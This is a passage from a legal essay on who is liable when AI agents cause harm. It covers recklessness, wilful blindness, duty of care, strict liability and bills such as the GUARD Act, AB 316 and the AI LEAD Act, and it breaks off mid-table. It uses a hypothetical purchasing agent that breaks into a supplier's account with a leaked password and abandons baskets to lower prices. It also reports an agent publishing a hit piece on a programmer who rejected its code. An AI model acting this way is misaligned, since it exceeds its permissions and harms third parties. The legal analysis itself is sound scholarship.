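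The software company chose to release the purchasing agent, the furniture maker chose to give it free use of the web, and the buyer chose to send the request. These decisions leave records such as e-mails, test reports and minutes, whereas nobody decided that the agent should use the leaked password. Some rules would still require a mental state, but about a kind of risk rather than a particular output. Others assign responsibility by role, so a developer or deployer must answer for the system regardless of what anyone there was thinking.

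### Recklessness towards a kind of harm

Recklessness is a good fit for the decision to deploy because it already concerns risk. Under the Model Penal Code, a reckless person can be responsible for a result they did not foresee if it involves the same kind of harm they risked and is not too remote or accidental. If the software company's managers knew that their agent sometimes logged in with strangers' passwords, a prosecutor would not have to show that they had thought of this supplier or this list.

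How large the risk looks depends on which decision the court examines. If one purchase in a million involves a break-in, the risk in any single purchase is tiny, but releasing a product that makes ten million purchases a year makes about ten break-ins almost certain. It is fairer to judge the company on the release, since its managers made one decision that covered all ten million purchases. The court must then count the benefits too, because a risk is reckless only if it is unjustifiable, and ten million useful purchases may outweigh ten break-ins. Those benefits would not excuse the company if it could have cheaply blocked the product from using strangers' passwords without losing the purchases. The buyer took only the tiny risk, having decided on a single purchase.

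The law can judge the decision to deploy only where the rule accepts recklessness. The spoofing ban and the CFAA's rule on access do not, so legislators would have to change them. The AI Agent Accountability Act might change the CFAA in this way for operators.

### Looking away on purpose

If a rule requires knowledge, a court may accept wilful blindness in its place. In the leading American case, *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011, reproduced on FindLaw), a Hong Kong company called Pentalpha copied everything but the appearance of an SEB deep fryer. It had bought the fryer locally, where it carried no American patent markings. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check for patents but didn't tell him about the copying, and he didn't find SEB's patent. SEB sued Pentalpha for inducing other companies to infringe the patent, a claim that requires knowing that their sales would infringe it.

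The lower court had ruled that deliberately disregarding a known risk was a form of actual knowledge. The Supreme Court disagreed, because that would turn recklessness into knowledge. It set out two requirements for wilful blindness:

- The defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists.
- The defendant must take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it.

Eight justices found enough evidence that Pentalpha had met both parts of the test. Justice Anthony Kennedy dissented, arguing that wilful blindness is not knowledge. The case was civil, but the majority took the test from criminal law.

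Suppose a tester at the software company warns a manager that the agent is probably using leaked passwords, and the manager cancels the test that would have confirmed it. A jury could easily find wilful blindness. If the company never thought about passwords and never tested for them, neither requirement is met, so the doctrine does not apply.

The result also depends on which fact the rule requires the company to know. A company whose agent used a stranger's password in 12 of 10,000 simulated purchases knows that the product sometimes does this, but doesn't believe there is a high probability that the next purchase will involve a break-in. Wilful blindness can replace knowledge of the tendency, but not knowledge of a particular break-in, because the company didn't think any one break-in was likely.

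### Adding up what employees know

In a large company, the relevant facts may be spread across several people. A tester may know that the agent uses leaked passwords, while a sales manager knows that the furniture maker will give it unrestricted web access. Perhaps neither realises how dangerous the combination is.

Some American courts let jurors combine what different employees knew and treat it as the company's knowledge. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller cheques at once, and the bank failed to report 31 of the withdrawals. The trial judge told jurors that if three employees each knew a different part of the reporting rules, the bank knew all of them. The appeals court approved, because a company could otherwise avoid liability by dividing up its work. The offence also had to be wilful,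 and for that the judges relied on evidence that the bank had been flagrantly indifferent to its duties, not just on the combined knowledge of innocent employees.

Other courts have refused to combine what different employees knew. The English judge Patrick Devlin gave the classic reason in 1951, when he said that two innocent states of mind do not add up to a dishonest one. In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., set aside a finding that a contractor had knowingly made false claims to the government, because the trial judge had let jurors combine employees' knowledge. In securities fraud cases, the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, looks for an individual responsible for the statement who had the required state of mind.

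The objection is strongest for fraud, which involves dishonesty, and weaker for a rule that depends only on what a company knew about its product. Even under such a rule, pooling employees' knowledge includes only what people knew, so a warning in the agent's log would not count if no employee had read it.

English law also shows that a company can escape conviction when courts refuse to combine individuals' knowledge or fault. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge in Belgium with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. A manslaughter prosecution of the operating company failed because the judge would not add together the failings of different people, and no senior individual was guilty alone. Parliament later passed the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, which bases liability on how an organisation managed its activities instead of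 on one manager's guilt.

### Is it enough to choose a category of risk?

Hilbert argues that liability does not require anyone to have intended a specific output, provided that people's intentional decisions made that category of output "a foreseeable characteristic risk they chose to operate". He compares a developer to someone who makes dice. The maker of a die that can land only one way intends the result of every throw, while the maker of an ordinary die chooses only the range of possible results. If five identical throws in a row caused damage, the maker would know how often to expect it and could warn buyers, which might shift responsibility to them. (Hilbert puts the chance at 0.01%, which is right for a number chosen in advance. For any number, it is about 0.08%.) He describes a language model as a die with an astronomical number of sides, whose odds the developer shaped through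 training.

The comparison with dice rebuts developers' claim that chance chose the words. It works less well for new kinds of harm. A dice maker knows every possible outcome and can calculate the odds, while a developer can only estimate them from tests, and they change with each request and each tool an agent can use. Nobody had listed "abandoning 5,000 baskets to lower a price" as a possible outcome.

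Hilbert also cites the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who wrote that people intend the means they take to their chosen ends. This supports his case less than it seems to, because the agent, not the software company, chose the password as a means.

Hilbert divides responsibility by stage. Developers would answer for a system's basic tendencies and for failures known from testing, deployers for its setting and safeguards, and users for their instructions and for stepping in when something goes wrong. At each stage, blame would depend on what a party "knew or should have known". Recklessness requires awareness, so "should have known" is not enough. Choosing to operate a system that poses a category of risk is reckless only if someone was aware of that category and the risk was substantial and unjustifiable.

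### The GUARD Act

A bill in Congress would apply a mental state requirement to the decision to offer a chatbot. As introduced in October 2025, the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2025) would have made it a crime to design, develop or make available a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that it "poses a risk" of soliciting minors to engage in sexually explicit conduct. The fine would have been up to $100,000 per offence. A separate offence covered chatbots that encourage suicide or violence.

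That wording was very broad, because almost any general chatbot poses some risk of producing sexual content for a child, and its developer knows this. A defendant could also be guilty of recklessly disregarding the possibility that a risk existed.

The Senate Judiciary Committee rewrote both offences.

| | As introduced | As the committee amended it |
|---|---|---|
| **Decision covered** | Designing, developing or making available a chatbot | Making a chatbot publicly available |
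| **Mental state** | Knowledge or reckless disregard | The same |
| **Sexual content: what it must be about** | That the chatbot poses a risk of soliciting minors | That the chatbot engages minors in such conduct or provides them with such material |
| **Suicide and violence: what it must be about** | That the chatbot encourages, promotes or coerces them | That the chatbot solicits, induces or coerces minors to commit them |
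| **Maximum fine per offence** | $100,000 | $250,000 |

Under the amended version, prosecutors would have to show that the company offered its chatbot to the public while knowing that it was doing these things to minors, or while consciously disregarding that possibility. They would not have to prove that anyone intended or predicted a particular conversation. A company that received credible complaints and changed nothing would be an obvious target. A developer that only supplied a model for another company's chatbot might escape liability, because the committee removed the words "design" and "develop".

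The offences don't say how often a chatbot must behave this way before it "solicits" minors, so one conversation among millions might be enough. They also don't say whether "per offense" means per release or per child, which could determine whether the fine is trivial or ruinous.

The committee approved the bill unanimously on 30 April 2026, according to Senator Hawley's office (*Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). Two House members introduced a companion bill the same day. The Senate version went onto the Senate calendar on 11 May, and the legislation tracker Bill Sponsor showed no full Senate vote as of mid-May. Like the AI Agent Accountability Act, the bill will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

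### California removes one excuse

California's AB 316 instead starts from the defendant's role. The law, which LASST cites against OpenAI, stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. According to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, a defendant can still present any other affirmative defence, "including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", and evidence about the comparative fault of others.

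If the supplier sued the software company in California, the company's arguments would fare as follows.

| Argument | Does AB 316 allow it? |
|---|---|
| The agent used the password on its own, so the company is not responsible | No |
| The login did not cause the supplier's loss | Yes, as evidence about causation |
| No reasonable company could have foreseen that the agent would use leaked passwords | Yes, as evidence about foreseeability |
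| The furniture maker was careless to give the agent free use of the web | Yes, as evidence of comparative fault |
| The supplier sued too late | Yes, as another affirmative defence |

The first and third arguments differ only slightly. A lawyer who is barred from telling jurors that the agent acted autonomously can still tell them that nobody could have expected what it did. But the opposing side can answer the third argument by pointing to what the company knew and tested, whereas the first would have ended the discussion by blaming the machine.

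The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) contained only the ban, without the exceptions, when it was introduced in January. TechNet, a technology industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce objected that judges might read it as excluding all evidence about an AI system. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) records that amendments in September clarified which defences and evidence remained available. The final wording is slightly odd because foreseeability and causation are usually for the plaintiff to prove, not affirmative defences, but it leaves little doubt that defendants can dispute them.

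AB 316 probably changes few outcomes. In *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had won with the argument the law bans, and gave Air Canada's failed attempt as its example. The law stops a company from avoiding liability by blaming the machine, but plaintiffs must still prove their case. Congress could also displace AB 316. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a draft federal bill would override state AI laws, though the effect on AB 316 would depend on the final wording.

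### Britain's rules for self-driving cars

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns responsibility by role much more completely. The government must first authorise a car as able to drive itself safely and legally. The Act's safety principles must aim for authorised cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Each authorised car has a company responsible for it, called the authorised self-driving entity, which will usually be the manufacturer or the software developer.

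The person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge". While the car is driving itself, that person is not guilty of offences that result from how it drives, such as speeding or running a red light. They remain responsible for other things, such as insurance. They may stop watching the road but can't fall asleep. The car can ask them to take over, and after a set period they lose their protection whether or not they have responded.

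The company must ensure that the car continues to meet the standard for authorisation. If the car does something that would be an offence for a human driver, regulators can investigate, fine the company, order it to fix the problem or suspend the authorisation. They do not have to prove that anyone at the company intended or foresaw the mistake. Criminal liability is narrower, and applies if the company gives regulators false or misleading safety information or withholds information it had to provide. The offence is more serious if this leads to a death or serious injury.

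The Act protects drivers from being unfairly punished for how a car drives itself, but only if the car is authorised. It would not have protected Kevin Aziz Riad, who had to watch the road while using Autopilot, or Rafaela Vasquez, whose job was to supervise a test car. Under the Act, a death may also lead to no conviction if the company was honest with regulators and the person in the seat did nothing wrong. In 2025 the government planned to implement the Act in full in the second half of 2027, so nobody yet knows how well this division of responsibility will work.

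Parliament could write such rules because driving is a single activity with a long-established rulebook, and every authorised car has an identifiable company behind it. Lawmakers might do the same for an agent that schedules hospital operations. But a general agent that both buys timber and edits contracts has no equivalent of the "careful and competent driver" standard.

### When testing creates evidence

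Rules that depend on awareness give companies a reason to avoid testing, and judging the decision to deploy can strengthen that incentive. A test can show that the agent sometimes uses strangers' passwords, even though it can't predict the agent's use of the leaked password. If knowing about that kind of behaviour is enough for liability, a test report that was useless as evidence of intent becomes the best evidence against the company.

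Incident reports spread knowledge to firms that ran no tests of their own. But claimants can then use a company's honest report as evidence against it and its competitors, which may make the next company slower to disclose.

American evidence law already deals with a similar fear. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence generally bars claimants from using repairs made after an accident to prove that the defendant was at fault, partly so that defendants aren't afraid to make them. The rule doesn't cover tests done before an accident. Congress could extend it to them, but claimants would then lose their best evidence in cases where a company found a danger and ignored it. The British approach is better on this point, because a company must give regulators safety information and commits a crime by withholding it. AB 316 doesn't solve the problem, because it leaves foreseeability open and a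 bad test result still helps a plaintiff in California.

### A known risk of almost everything

Decina knew of one specific risk, that he might lose consciousness at the wheel. The developer of a general-purpose model knows that the model might give dangerous medical advice, help a fraudster, insult a customer or break into a computer. Hilbert cites OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of psychosis or mania, which he calculates as 630,000 people. OpenAI therefore knows that it serves vulnerable users, but the figure doesn't show how many of them ChatGPT has harmed.

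If awareness of a broad category were enough, every developer of a general chatbot would meet the awareness requirement for nearly every harm on the day of release. The requirement would no longer separate careful companies from careless ones, and jurors would have to decide only whether the risk was justified. That is close to asking whether the company took reasonable care, but a finding of recklessness can bring punitive damages or a conviction. Judge Cason avoided this result in *Walters* by treating general knowledge of ChatGPT's errors as insufficient.

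A court could instead require that the company was aware of a category of behavior narrow enough to suggest a specific safeguard. The knowledge that an agent may cause harm online is too general. But if a company knew that its agent uses passwords from leaked lists, it could have restricted the agent's use of passwords, and jurors can judge its choice not to. The Senate committee narrowed the GUARD Act in a similar way when it changed the bill's wording from a chatbot that "poses a risk" to one that actually engages minors in sexual conduct.

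### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so that anyone can download, change and run a copy. A court can then judge only one decision by the developer, the release. The developer usually can't see what the copies do and can't recall them, so if it learns a month later that the model helps agents break into accounts, nobody can accuse it of leaving the system running. That makes the decision to publish more serious, and a developer that had already seen the behaviour in its own tests could be reckless in publishing. But if someone else later strips out the safeguards, the developer can argue that it released a different model from the one that caused the harm.

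Hilbert would reduce the original developer's share of responsibility when somebody removes a model's safeguards, and increase the share of those who deploy and use the altered model. He also thinks clear warnings could shift responsibility to these parties without holding back open development. This is fair if they can pay, but a victim may find that the person who altered the model is anonymous and the person who ran it has no money. Hilbert suggests borrowing from American pollution law for cases with many contributors, so that each party would owe its share of the cost unless it could show otherwise.

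AB 316 would prevent all of them from blaming the model, but each could still blame the others. The amended GUARD Act might not apply to the release, because it defines a chatbot as an interactive service or software application, and a file of weights is arguably neither until somebody builds a program around it. Under the British scheme, nobody would be responsible unless a company agreed to answer for the finished product.

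## Would a duty of care work better?

Recklessness and wilful blindness both require proof that a person was aware of a risk, but someone can breach a duty of care without noticing any danger. Ayres and Balkin want the law of AI to rely mainly on standards like this. They describe AI programs as "risky agents" that act for people but have no intentions of their own.

### Why drop the mental state?

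Ayres and Balkin would hold the people and companies behind an AI program liable through either of two techniques that courts already use. A court can presume that the program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. Or it can ignore intention and compare conduct with an outside standard, as contract law does when it gives a person's words the meaning a reasonable listener would take from them.

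Where a rule makes people liable only if they acted with purpose, knowledge or recklessness, one proposal would instead require reasonable care from the people who design, maintain and use the AI program. Where the rule for humans is already stricter than reasonable care, it would stay the same. An adviser who owes clients the highest level of care would still owe it after handing the work to software, because people shouldn't be able to reduce their duties by replacing an employee with a program.

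Ayres and Balkin argue that the best reason for requiring a mental state is to protect human liberty. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors must prove that a person accused of making threats online had some awareness of how threatening the messages were. Without that requirement, people might censor themselves for fear of breaking the law by accident. Ayres and Balkin see no such liberty to protect in an AI program, because it cannot be scared into censoring itself.

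The weakness of a duty of care is that fear of liability can make the company behind the program too cautious. A developer that must pay for careless falsehoods about politicians may also block true statements about them, and its users would lose accurate answers. Ayres and Balkin reply that the law doesn't excuse a malicious speaker just because an audience wants to listen, but their reply covers only lies, not the true statements a cautious company would remove. Their proposal would also need support from higher courts, since Judge Cason required Walters to prove actual malice against OpenAI.

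### Duties for developers and users

In defamation cases, Ayres and Balkin would compare a language model to a badly designed product. A journalist is supposed to research a story before publishing it, but a model only predicts text. They would require developers to take reasonable care in several ways:

- choosing the material used to train the model
- building filters that catch harmful output
- testing for risks and reducing them
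- updating the system as new problems appear
- warning users when a model is especially likely to defame someone

A warning would not excuse careless design, so OpenAI's warnings would have helped it less than they did in *Walters*. Developers would also have to plan for people who deliberately use a model to defame others. When several companies build a system together, each one's duty would depend on its role.

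A user's duties would cover writing prompts and publishing the results. Someone who writes a prompt to get damaging material about a public figure, true or not, and publishes the result would be acting with actual malice. Other users would have to word their prompts with reasonable care and check the answers before passing them on. This duty to check could shrink if false answers became rare enough for people to rely on the model.

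In copyright, Ayres and Balkin would change the defence of fair use, which permits some copying without a licence. Courts now compare one new work with one original, which makes little sense for a model that can produce endless works. A developer would instead have a defence if it took reasonable steps to reduce copying, such as filtering out text that closely matches its training material, blocking prompts that contain unlicensed works and responding to owners' requests for removal. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, already lets users block suggestions that match public code. Licensing every work would be difficult because the training data includes material by countless small authors, some of whom cannot be found.

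Under this defence, a poet whose poem got past a good filter would get no compensation. Any standard of reasonable care has this result, because it leaves the loss with the victim when the defendant was careful enough.

### The parts of a negligence claim

A claimant has to prove each part of a negligence claim to be more likely than not. Lawfare, a legal publication, notes that the wording varies from state to state, but the usual parts are these:

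- **Duty:** the defendant owed the claimant reasonable care.
- **Breach:** the defendant took less care than a reasonable person would have.
- **Cause:** the harm would not have happened without that lapse.
- **Scope of liability:** the harm was of a kind that made the conduct careless.

The claimant must also have suffered a loss that the law compensates.

Unpredictable outputs rarely affect the duty itself. Anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical injury ordinarily owes reasonable care. The main gap is purely financial loss, so the timber supplier's claim could fail. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan proposes that courts fill part of this gap by extending the duty to economic and emotional injury when a general-purpose model behaves much as a person does when committing a serious wrong. A model that logs in with a stolen password would probably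 qualify.

To prove a breach, the supplier must identify a precaution that was worth taking. Krook expects developers to argue that AI's benefits, such as a cure for cancer, outweigh even large risks. He objects that companies can't claim to foresee the benefits while calling the harms unforeseeable. A simpler answer is that Learned Hand's formula applies to one precaution at a time, and stopping a purchasing agent from using other people's passwords doesn't require giving up a cancer cure.

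Unpredictability can be a bigger obstacle to proving causation. Suppose the agent breaks into an account once in a million purchases, and the supplier argues that the software company should have run 10,000 test purchases before release. Those tests would have had only about a 1% chance of revealing the behaviour, so the supplier couldn't show that they would have prevented the break-in. A complaint about the missing restriction on passwords is much stronger, because that restriction would have stopped the login whether or not anyone had predicted it.

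Some systems are so opaque that a claimant can't prove fault. The British Columbia Law Institute, a law-reform body, would keep the ordinary rules of negligence but add a presumption to help claimants in some of these cases.

### Errors that a user cannot see

*Negligence and AI's Human Users* (Selbst, 2020) argues that negligence fits badly when a person relies on a tool whose mistakes they can't detect. Some AI systems copy human abilities, so people can check them. If a car's camera system labels a bus as a dog, anyone can see the error. But hospitals buy a diagnostic tool partly because it finds patterns that doctors miss. When it suggests a rare disease the doctor had not considered, the doctor has no principled way to tell an insight from a mistake.

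Selbst reasons that if it was reasonable to use the tool at all, it can't be unreasonable to miss an error that no doctor could have spotted. A court could hold the doctor liable for every such error, which would be strict liability, or for none of them.

He illustrates the drawback with a hypothetical tool that greatly improves the diagnosis of a disease in men and slightly improves it in women. Before the tool, a woman could sue if her doctor carelessly missed the disease. With the tool, nearly as many women go undiagnosed, but they can no longer recover damages because their doctors reasonably followed a tool that is safer overall.

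Tools that reveal their reasoning help in some cases. Researchers built a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and showed which factors it used. It rated patients with asthma as lower-risk. These patients did die less often in the data, probably because they noticed breathing problems early and received emergency treatment. But a doctor would know that asthma doesn't protect against pneumonia, and one who followed the model anyway might be negligent. If the model had linked pneumonia to skin cancer instead, the doctor wouldn't have known whether to believe it.

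### The kind of harm and the way it happens

An answer to Selbst starts from the rule that a defendant need only have been able to foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it would happen. The classic British case is *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963). Post Office workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it. Two boys went in to explore, and a lamp fell down the hole and caused an explosion that badly burned one of them. The House of Lords held that there was liability because anyone could have expected a child to get burned by a lamp, even though nobody could have expected the explosion.

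*The Wagon Mound* (1961) shows the limit of the rule. A ship spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour. The oil drifted to a wharf where men were welding, and it caught fire. On the evidence at trial, the ship's operators could not reasonably have known that this oil would burn on water. The Privy Council, which then heard appeals from Australia, held that they weren't liable for the fire, even though they could have foreseen that oil would foul the wharf.

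Other victims of the same fire sued separately and won in 1966. They had better evidence that a competent ship's engineer would have recognised a small risk of fire. Stopping the leak would have cost nothing, so ignoring even a small risk was negligent. Claimants against AI companies could learn from this, because whether a court finds harm foreseeable depends partly on how well they prove what an expert would have known.

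For the software company, the foreseeable kind of harm is a break-in to someone's account, and the leaked list is only how it happened.

Selbst accepts this rule and agrees that, under current doctrine, courts would probably call most errors by advisory tools foreseeable. He doesn't think it solves the doctor's problem, and he is right. In *Hughes*, the workers had already been careless in leaving the manhole unattended, and the rule determined how far their liability extended. A claimant against the doctor must first prove that someone was careless, and the rule doesn't help with that.

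Still, Selbst is too quick to infer that users can't prevent errors they can't detect. Suppose a tool wrongly clears 20 of every 1,000 patients, each error causes a loss of $10,000, and a second test would catch them all. The errors cost $200,000. If the second test costs $100 per patient, testing everyone costs $100,000, and a doctor who skips it may well be negligent even without knowing which 20 patients are at risk. If it costs $300 per patient, testing everyone costs more than the errors, so skipping it is reasonable. Selbst partly allows for this when he discusses a proposal to require more validation for riskier treatments.

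So a duty of care works for users only when they have a practical way to check the output. A lawyer can look up every case in a brief without knowing in advance which one ChatGPT invented. The furniture maker's buyer has no such check, because a stolen price looks the same as one the supplier offered.

A duty of care works better for developers. They can restrict an agent's tools, test it, watch for failures and change it after release. These precautions can reduce harm even if nobody predicts a particular output. But a developer may escape liability for a new kind of harm, such as the fall in prices after the agent abandons 5,000 online baskets. Selbst wrote in 2020 that such surprises were unlikely because every AI product then had a limited purpose. He warned that this could change as systems became more general and autonomous, which has happened with today's agents.

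### When failures become common knowledge

Krook also finds it hard to call users negligent. If someone tells an agent to send an e-mail, they can foresee that it will write the message and press "send", so they may be liable if the message defames somebody. But an agent with a broader goal may take hundreds of steps that its user never considered. Approving each one would make the work very slow, and it isn't always obvious which steps are critical, since an ordinary e-mail might contain a company's secrets.

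He predicts that users' duties will grow as agents' failures become common knowledge. In one incident he describes, an agent wrote and published a "personalized hit piece" about a programmer who had rejected its code. A user who hears about this and then lets an agent publish without restriction has a weaker excuse than the first user had.

Invented legal citations are already a well-known failure, but other failures may take longer to become common knowledge. Selbst gives three reasons: companies keep information about errors secret, a system trained on one hospital's data may fail differently elsewhere, and the technology may change before courts settle on a standard. He also gives a more hopeful example from Duke University's hospitals, where staff who worked with a tool for detecting sepsis gradually developed an intuition for how it behaved. To speed up such learning, he suggests publishing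 a collection of failures and rewarding people who find them.

A higher standard for users could also become unfair. Some partly automated cars drive themselves but require the driver to take over in an emergency, and people are bad at staying alert when they have nothing to do. If courts demanded constant attention, they would blame drivers for lapses that most people would make. If they excused the lapses, the victims would have to sue the manufacturer or go without compensation.

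### How a court would decide what is reasonable

Jurors usually compare a defendant with others in the same industry, but in American law an industry's custom is only evidence of reasonable care. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey because they had no working radios to receive the forecast. Although few tug companies supplied radios then, Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device.

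English law gives more weight to custom when the defendant is a professional. Under the *Bolam* test, as Krook explains, professionals are not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of their peers accepts, provided the practice is logically defensible. Krook would treat AI developers as professionals, but courts might hesitate to do so, since developers don't need a licence and have no governing body like the one for doctors.

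Several leading developers also publish safety frameworks that describe the dangers they test for and the safeguards they promise. If a company broke such a promise, a claimant could argue that it knew of a sensible precaution and skipped it. But American courts generally don't treat a company's internal rules as the legal standard, partly because doing so would discourage companies from aiming higher than the law requires. The frameworks also focus on catastrophic dangers, such as help with biological weapons, so they may contain little about leaked passwords.

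Technical standards could be more specific. Krook says simulated attacks, risk analysis and outside audits are becoming normal practice, and mentions a possible future standard from NIST, the American standards agency. Selbst warns that doctors won't learn from general guidance which errors are likely with a particular group of patients.

*Reasonable AI* (Diamantis, 2025) proposes that an AI system be considered negligent if it causes injuries more often than the combined average for all humans and AI systems doing the same thing. Suppose human drivers have two crashes per million miles and AI drivers have one. If AI drives a tenth of all miles, the combined rate is 1.9 crashes. If it drives half of them, the rate is 1.5. An AI car with a rate of 1.7 would therefore meet the standard at first but fail it once AI drove half of all miles.

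This standard would become stricter as AI improved, and nobody would have to explain an individual crash. But it would need reliable counts of injuries and activity, which are easier to get for driving than for purchasing. It could also excuse a company whose product was safer than average but lacked a cheap safeguard.

### The AI LEAD Act

Legislators could define some of these duties themselves. Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. In *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), published by his office, Hawley compares AI to a defective toy car, noting that parents can sue the maker if the car injures their child.

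The U.S. Senate bill *S. 2937* (2025) would let people sue a developer in federal court for failing to take reasonable care over an AI system's design or warnings. To prove a defective design, a claimant would have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. A claimant wouldn't have to show an alternative if the design was "manifestly unreasonable". The bill also includes the malfunction doctrine, so jurors could sometimes infer a defect without knowing exactly what went wrong.

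In a claim about warnings, the claimant would have to show that the developer knew of the risk or should have foreseen it, given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Developers wouldn't have to warn about obvious risks, but the bill presumes that no risk is obvious to a user under 18.

If a system broke a safety law, courts would treat it as defective with respect to the risks that law was meant to reduce. Compliance would count in the developer's favour, but a claimant could still argue that a careful company would have done more.

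The bill goes beyond negligence in one respect, by making developers strictly liable for products in an unreasonably dangerous defective condition, however careful they were. Claimants who sue for careless design must show an alternative design, and judges would have to decide whether claimants could avoid that requirement by suing under strict liability instead.

The timber supplier could propose an obvious alternative design, an agent that uses only the passwords its customer provides. But the bill allows individuals, groups of individuals and attorneys general to sue. It doesn't list companies, although its headings refer to harm to a "business or consumer". The furniture maker would normally be liable under the bill only if it had substantially modified or deliberately misused the agent. However, it could have to pay in the software company's place if that company was bankrupt or beyond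 the court's reach.

The bill was with the Senate Judiciary Committee in December 2025, and like the GUARD Act it will lapse unless the present Congress passes it. Members of Congress have since made other proposals, including the AI Agent Accountability Act. One reported version of that act would make developers liable for hacking they should have known their agents could do. In September 2026, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), senators were discussing a duty of care under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Such a power could lead developers to take precautions before anyone is hurt, but it wouldn't by itself compensate a victim. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts has proposed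 the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers.

### The American Law Institute's project

Judges may get guidance from the American Law Institute before Congress acts. In October 2024 the institute's council approved a project to set out principles for AI liability based on existing tort law. The institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* still lists the project as current in December 2026, and only members and participants can see its documents. The participants include judges, academics, lawyers for injured people, and staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI.

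Geistfeld and Ramakrishnan are leading the work. When the project began, Geistfeld said there were too few decided cases to summarise in a Restatement, so the institute is writing principles instead. Like the Model Penal Code, these will not bind anyone unless courts or legislators adopt them. Ramakrishnan's own article gives a qualified defence of negligence as the main basis for liability when companies develop and release general-purpose models.

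The American Law Institute has limited the project to bodily injury and property damage, partly because it is dealing with defamation, copyright and privacy elsewhere. The principles could therefore help a patient moved down the list by a hospital's scheduling agent. They would not cover the false accusation against Walters, and probably would not cover the timber supplier's lost profit.

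## Would strict liability solve the problem?

Under a duty of care, victims get no compensation if the defendant was careful enough. The software company would have to pay for the break-in at the timber supplier under strict liability, even if the company had restricted its purchasing agent's passwords as well as anyone could. The proposals here concern compensation, since criminal law accepts strict liability only within limits.

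Factkeepers' *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026), an article republished from The Conversation, argues for strict liability on the ground that the risk should move from society to the companies that hope to earn vast revenues from AI. But every existing form of strict liability covers only some harms, depending on a condition that an AI system may not meet.

### Four existing forms

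People who blast rock with dynamite pay for the damage even if they took every precaution. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it is uncommon and creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Strict liability covers only harm that comes from the danger that made the activity abnormal. In *Foster v. Preston Mill* (1954), blasting in Washington State frightened the mother mink on a farm more than two miles away, and they killed their young. The state's highest court refused to apply strict liability because the risk of frightening mink is not what makes blasting so dangerous. Buying timber through an agent wouldn't qualify as abnormally dangerous. Training the most advanced models is a better candidate, since few companies do it, though they would dispute how significant the risk is.

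The seller of a defective product is strictly liable, but the claimant has to show a defect. If one bottle leaves the factory with a crack, the manufacturer pays even if its inspections were excellent. Copies of a trained model are normally identical, so claimants usually have to prove that the design itself is defective. In many American states, they must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, which is close to proving negligence.

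Strict liability for animals depends on the kind of animal. A tiger's owner is liable for the injuries it causes even if the cage was sound. A dog's owner is strictly liable only if they knew, or had reason to know, that the dog was unusually dangerous, although many states have passed stricter laws on bites. If a court treated an AI agent like a dog, the first victim of a new kind of behaviour would probably lose, because the defendant would have had no reason to know of the danger. After the attack on Hugging Face, a developer testing agents for their hacking skills would look more like the tiger's owner.

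Employers are liable for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work, even if they hired and supervised carefully. But they are liable only if the employee committed a wrong, with whatever mental state that wrong requires. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out that an AI agent can't truly commit a tort unless it has a legal duty to violate, and gives this as a reason to impose such duties on agents.

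### Crashes that nobody can explain

*Machines Without Principals* (2014), by the Georgetown law professor David Vladeck, deals mainly with driverless cars. Vladeck expected existing product liability law to handle most crashes, because investigators would usually find a faulty part or a design mistake. When nobody could explain a crash, the malfunction doctrine might let jurors infer a defect, but he preferred strict liability that didn't depend on one.

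He expected driverless cars to be safer than the cars they replaced, so his argument doesn't rest on danger. He reasoned that the victim has done nothing wrong, that the companies can spread the cost through their prices, and that both sides avoid paying for a search for fault that may find nothing. He also thought predictable liability might encourage innovation more than the uncertainty of that search. If several companies had built the car, a court could hold them liable as a common enterprise without working out which one had made the mistake.

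Strict liability works well for cars, because a car that hits a pedestrian has plainly caused the kind of harm the law compensates. It works less well for a purchasing agent, because ordinary business also causes losses. If the agent negotiates a $400 discount, the supplier loses $400 but is owed nothing, whereas if the agent gets the same discount with a stolen password, somebody should compensate the supplier. Strict liability for agents therefore needs a way to separate wrongful losses from lawful ones, which the law often does for human conduct by looking at what the person intended or knew.

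### A million tasks

Strict liability can also affect whether a company deploys a system at all. Suppose a company gives an agent a million tasks, which will probably cause 10 harms of $50,000 each. A $200,000 safeguard would reduce the number of harms to 4. The deployment earns $300,000 before the cost of the safeguard and any damages.

| | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
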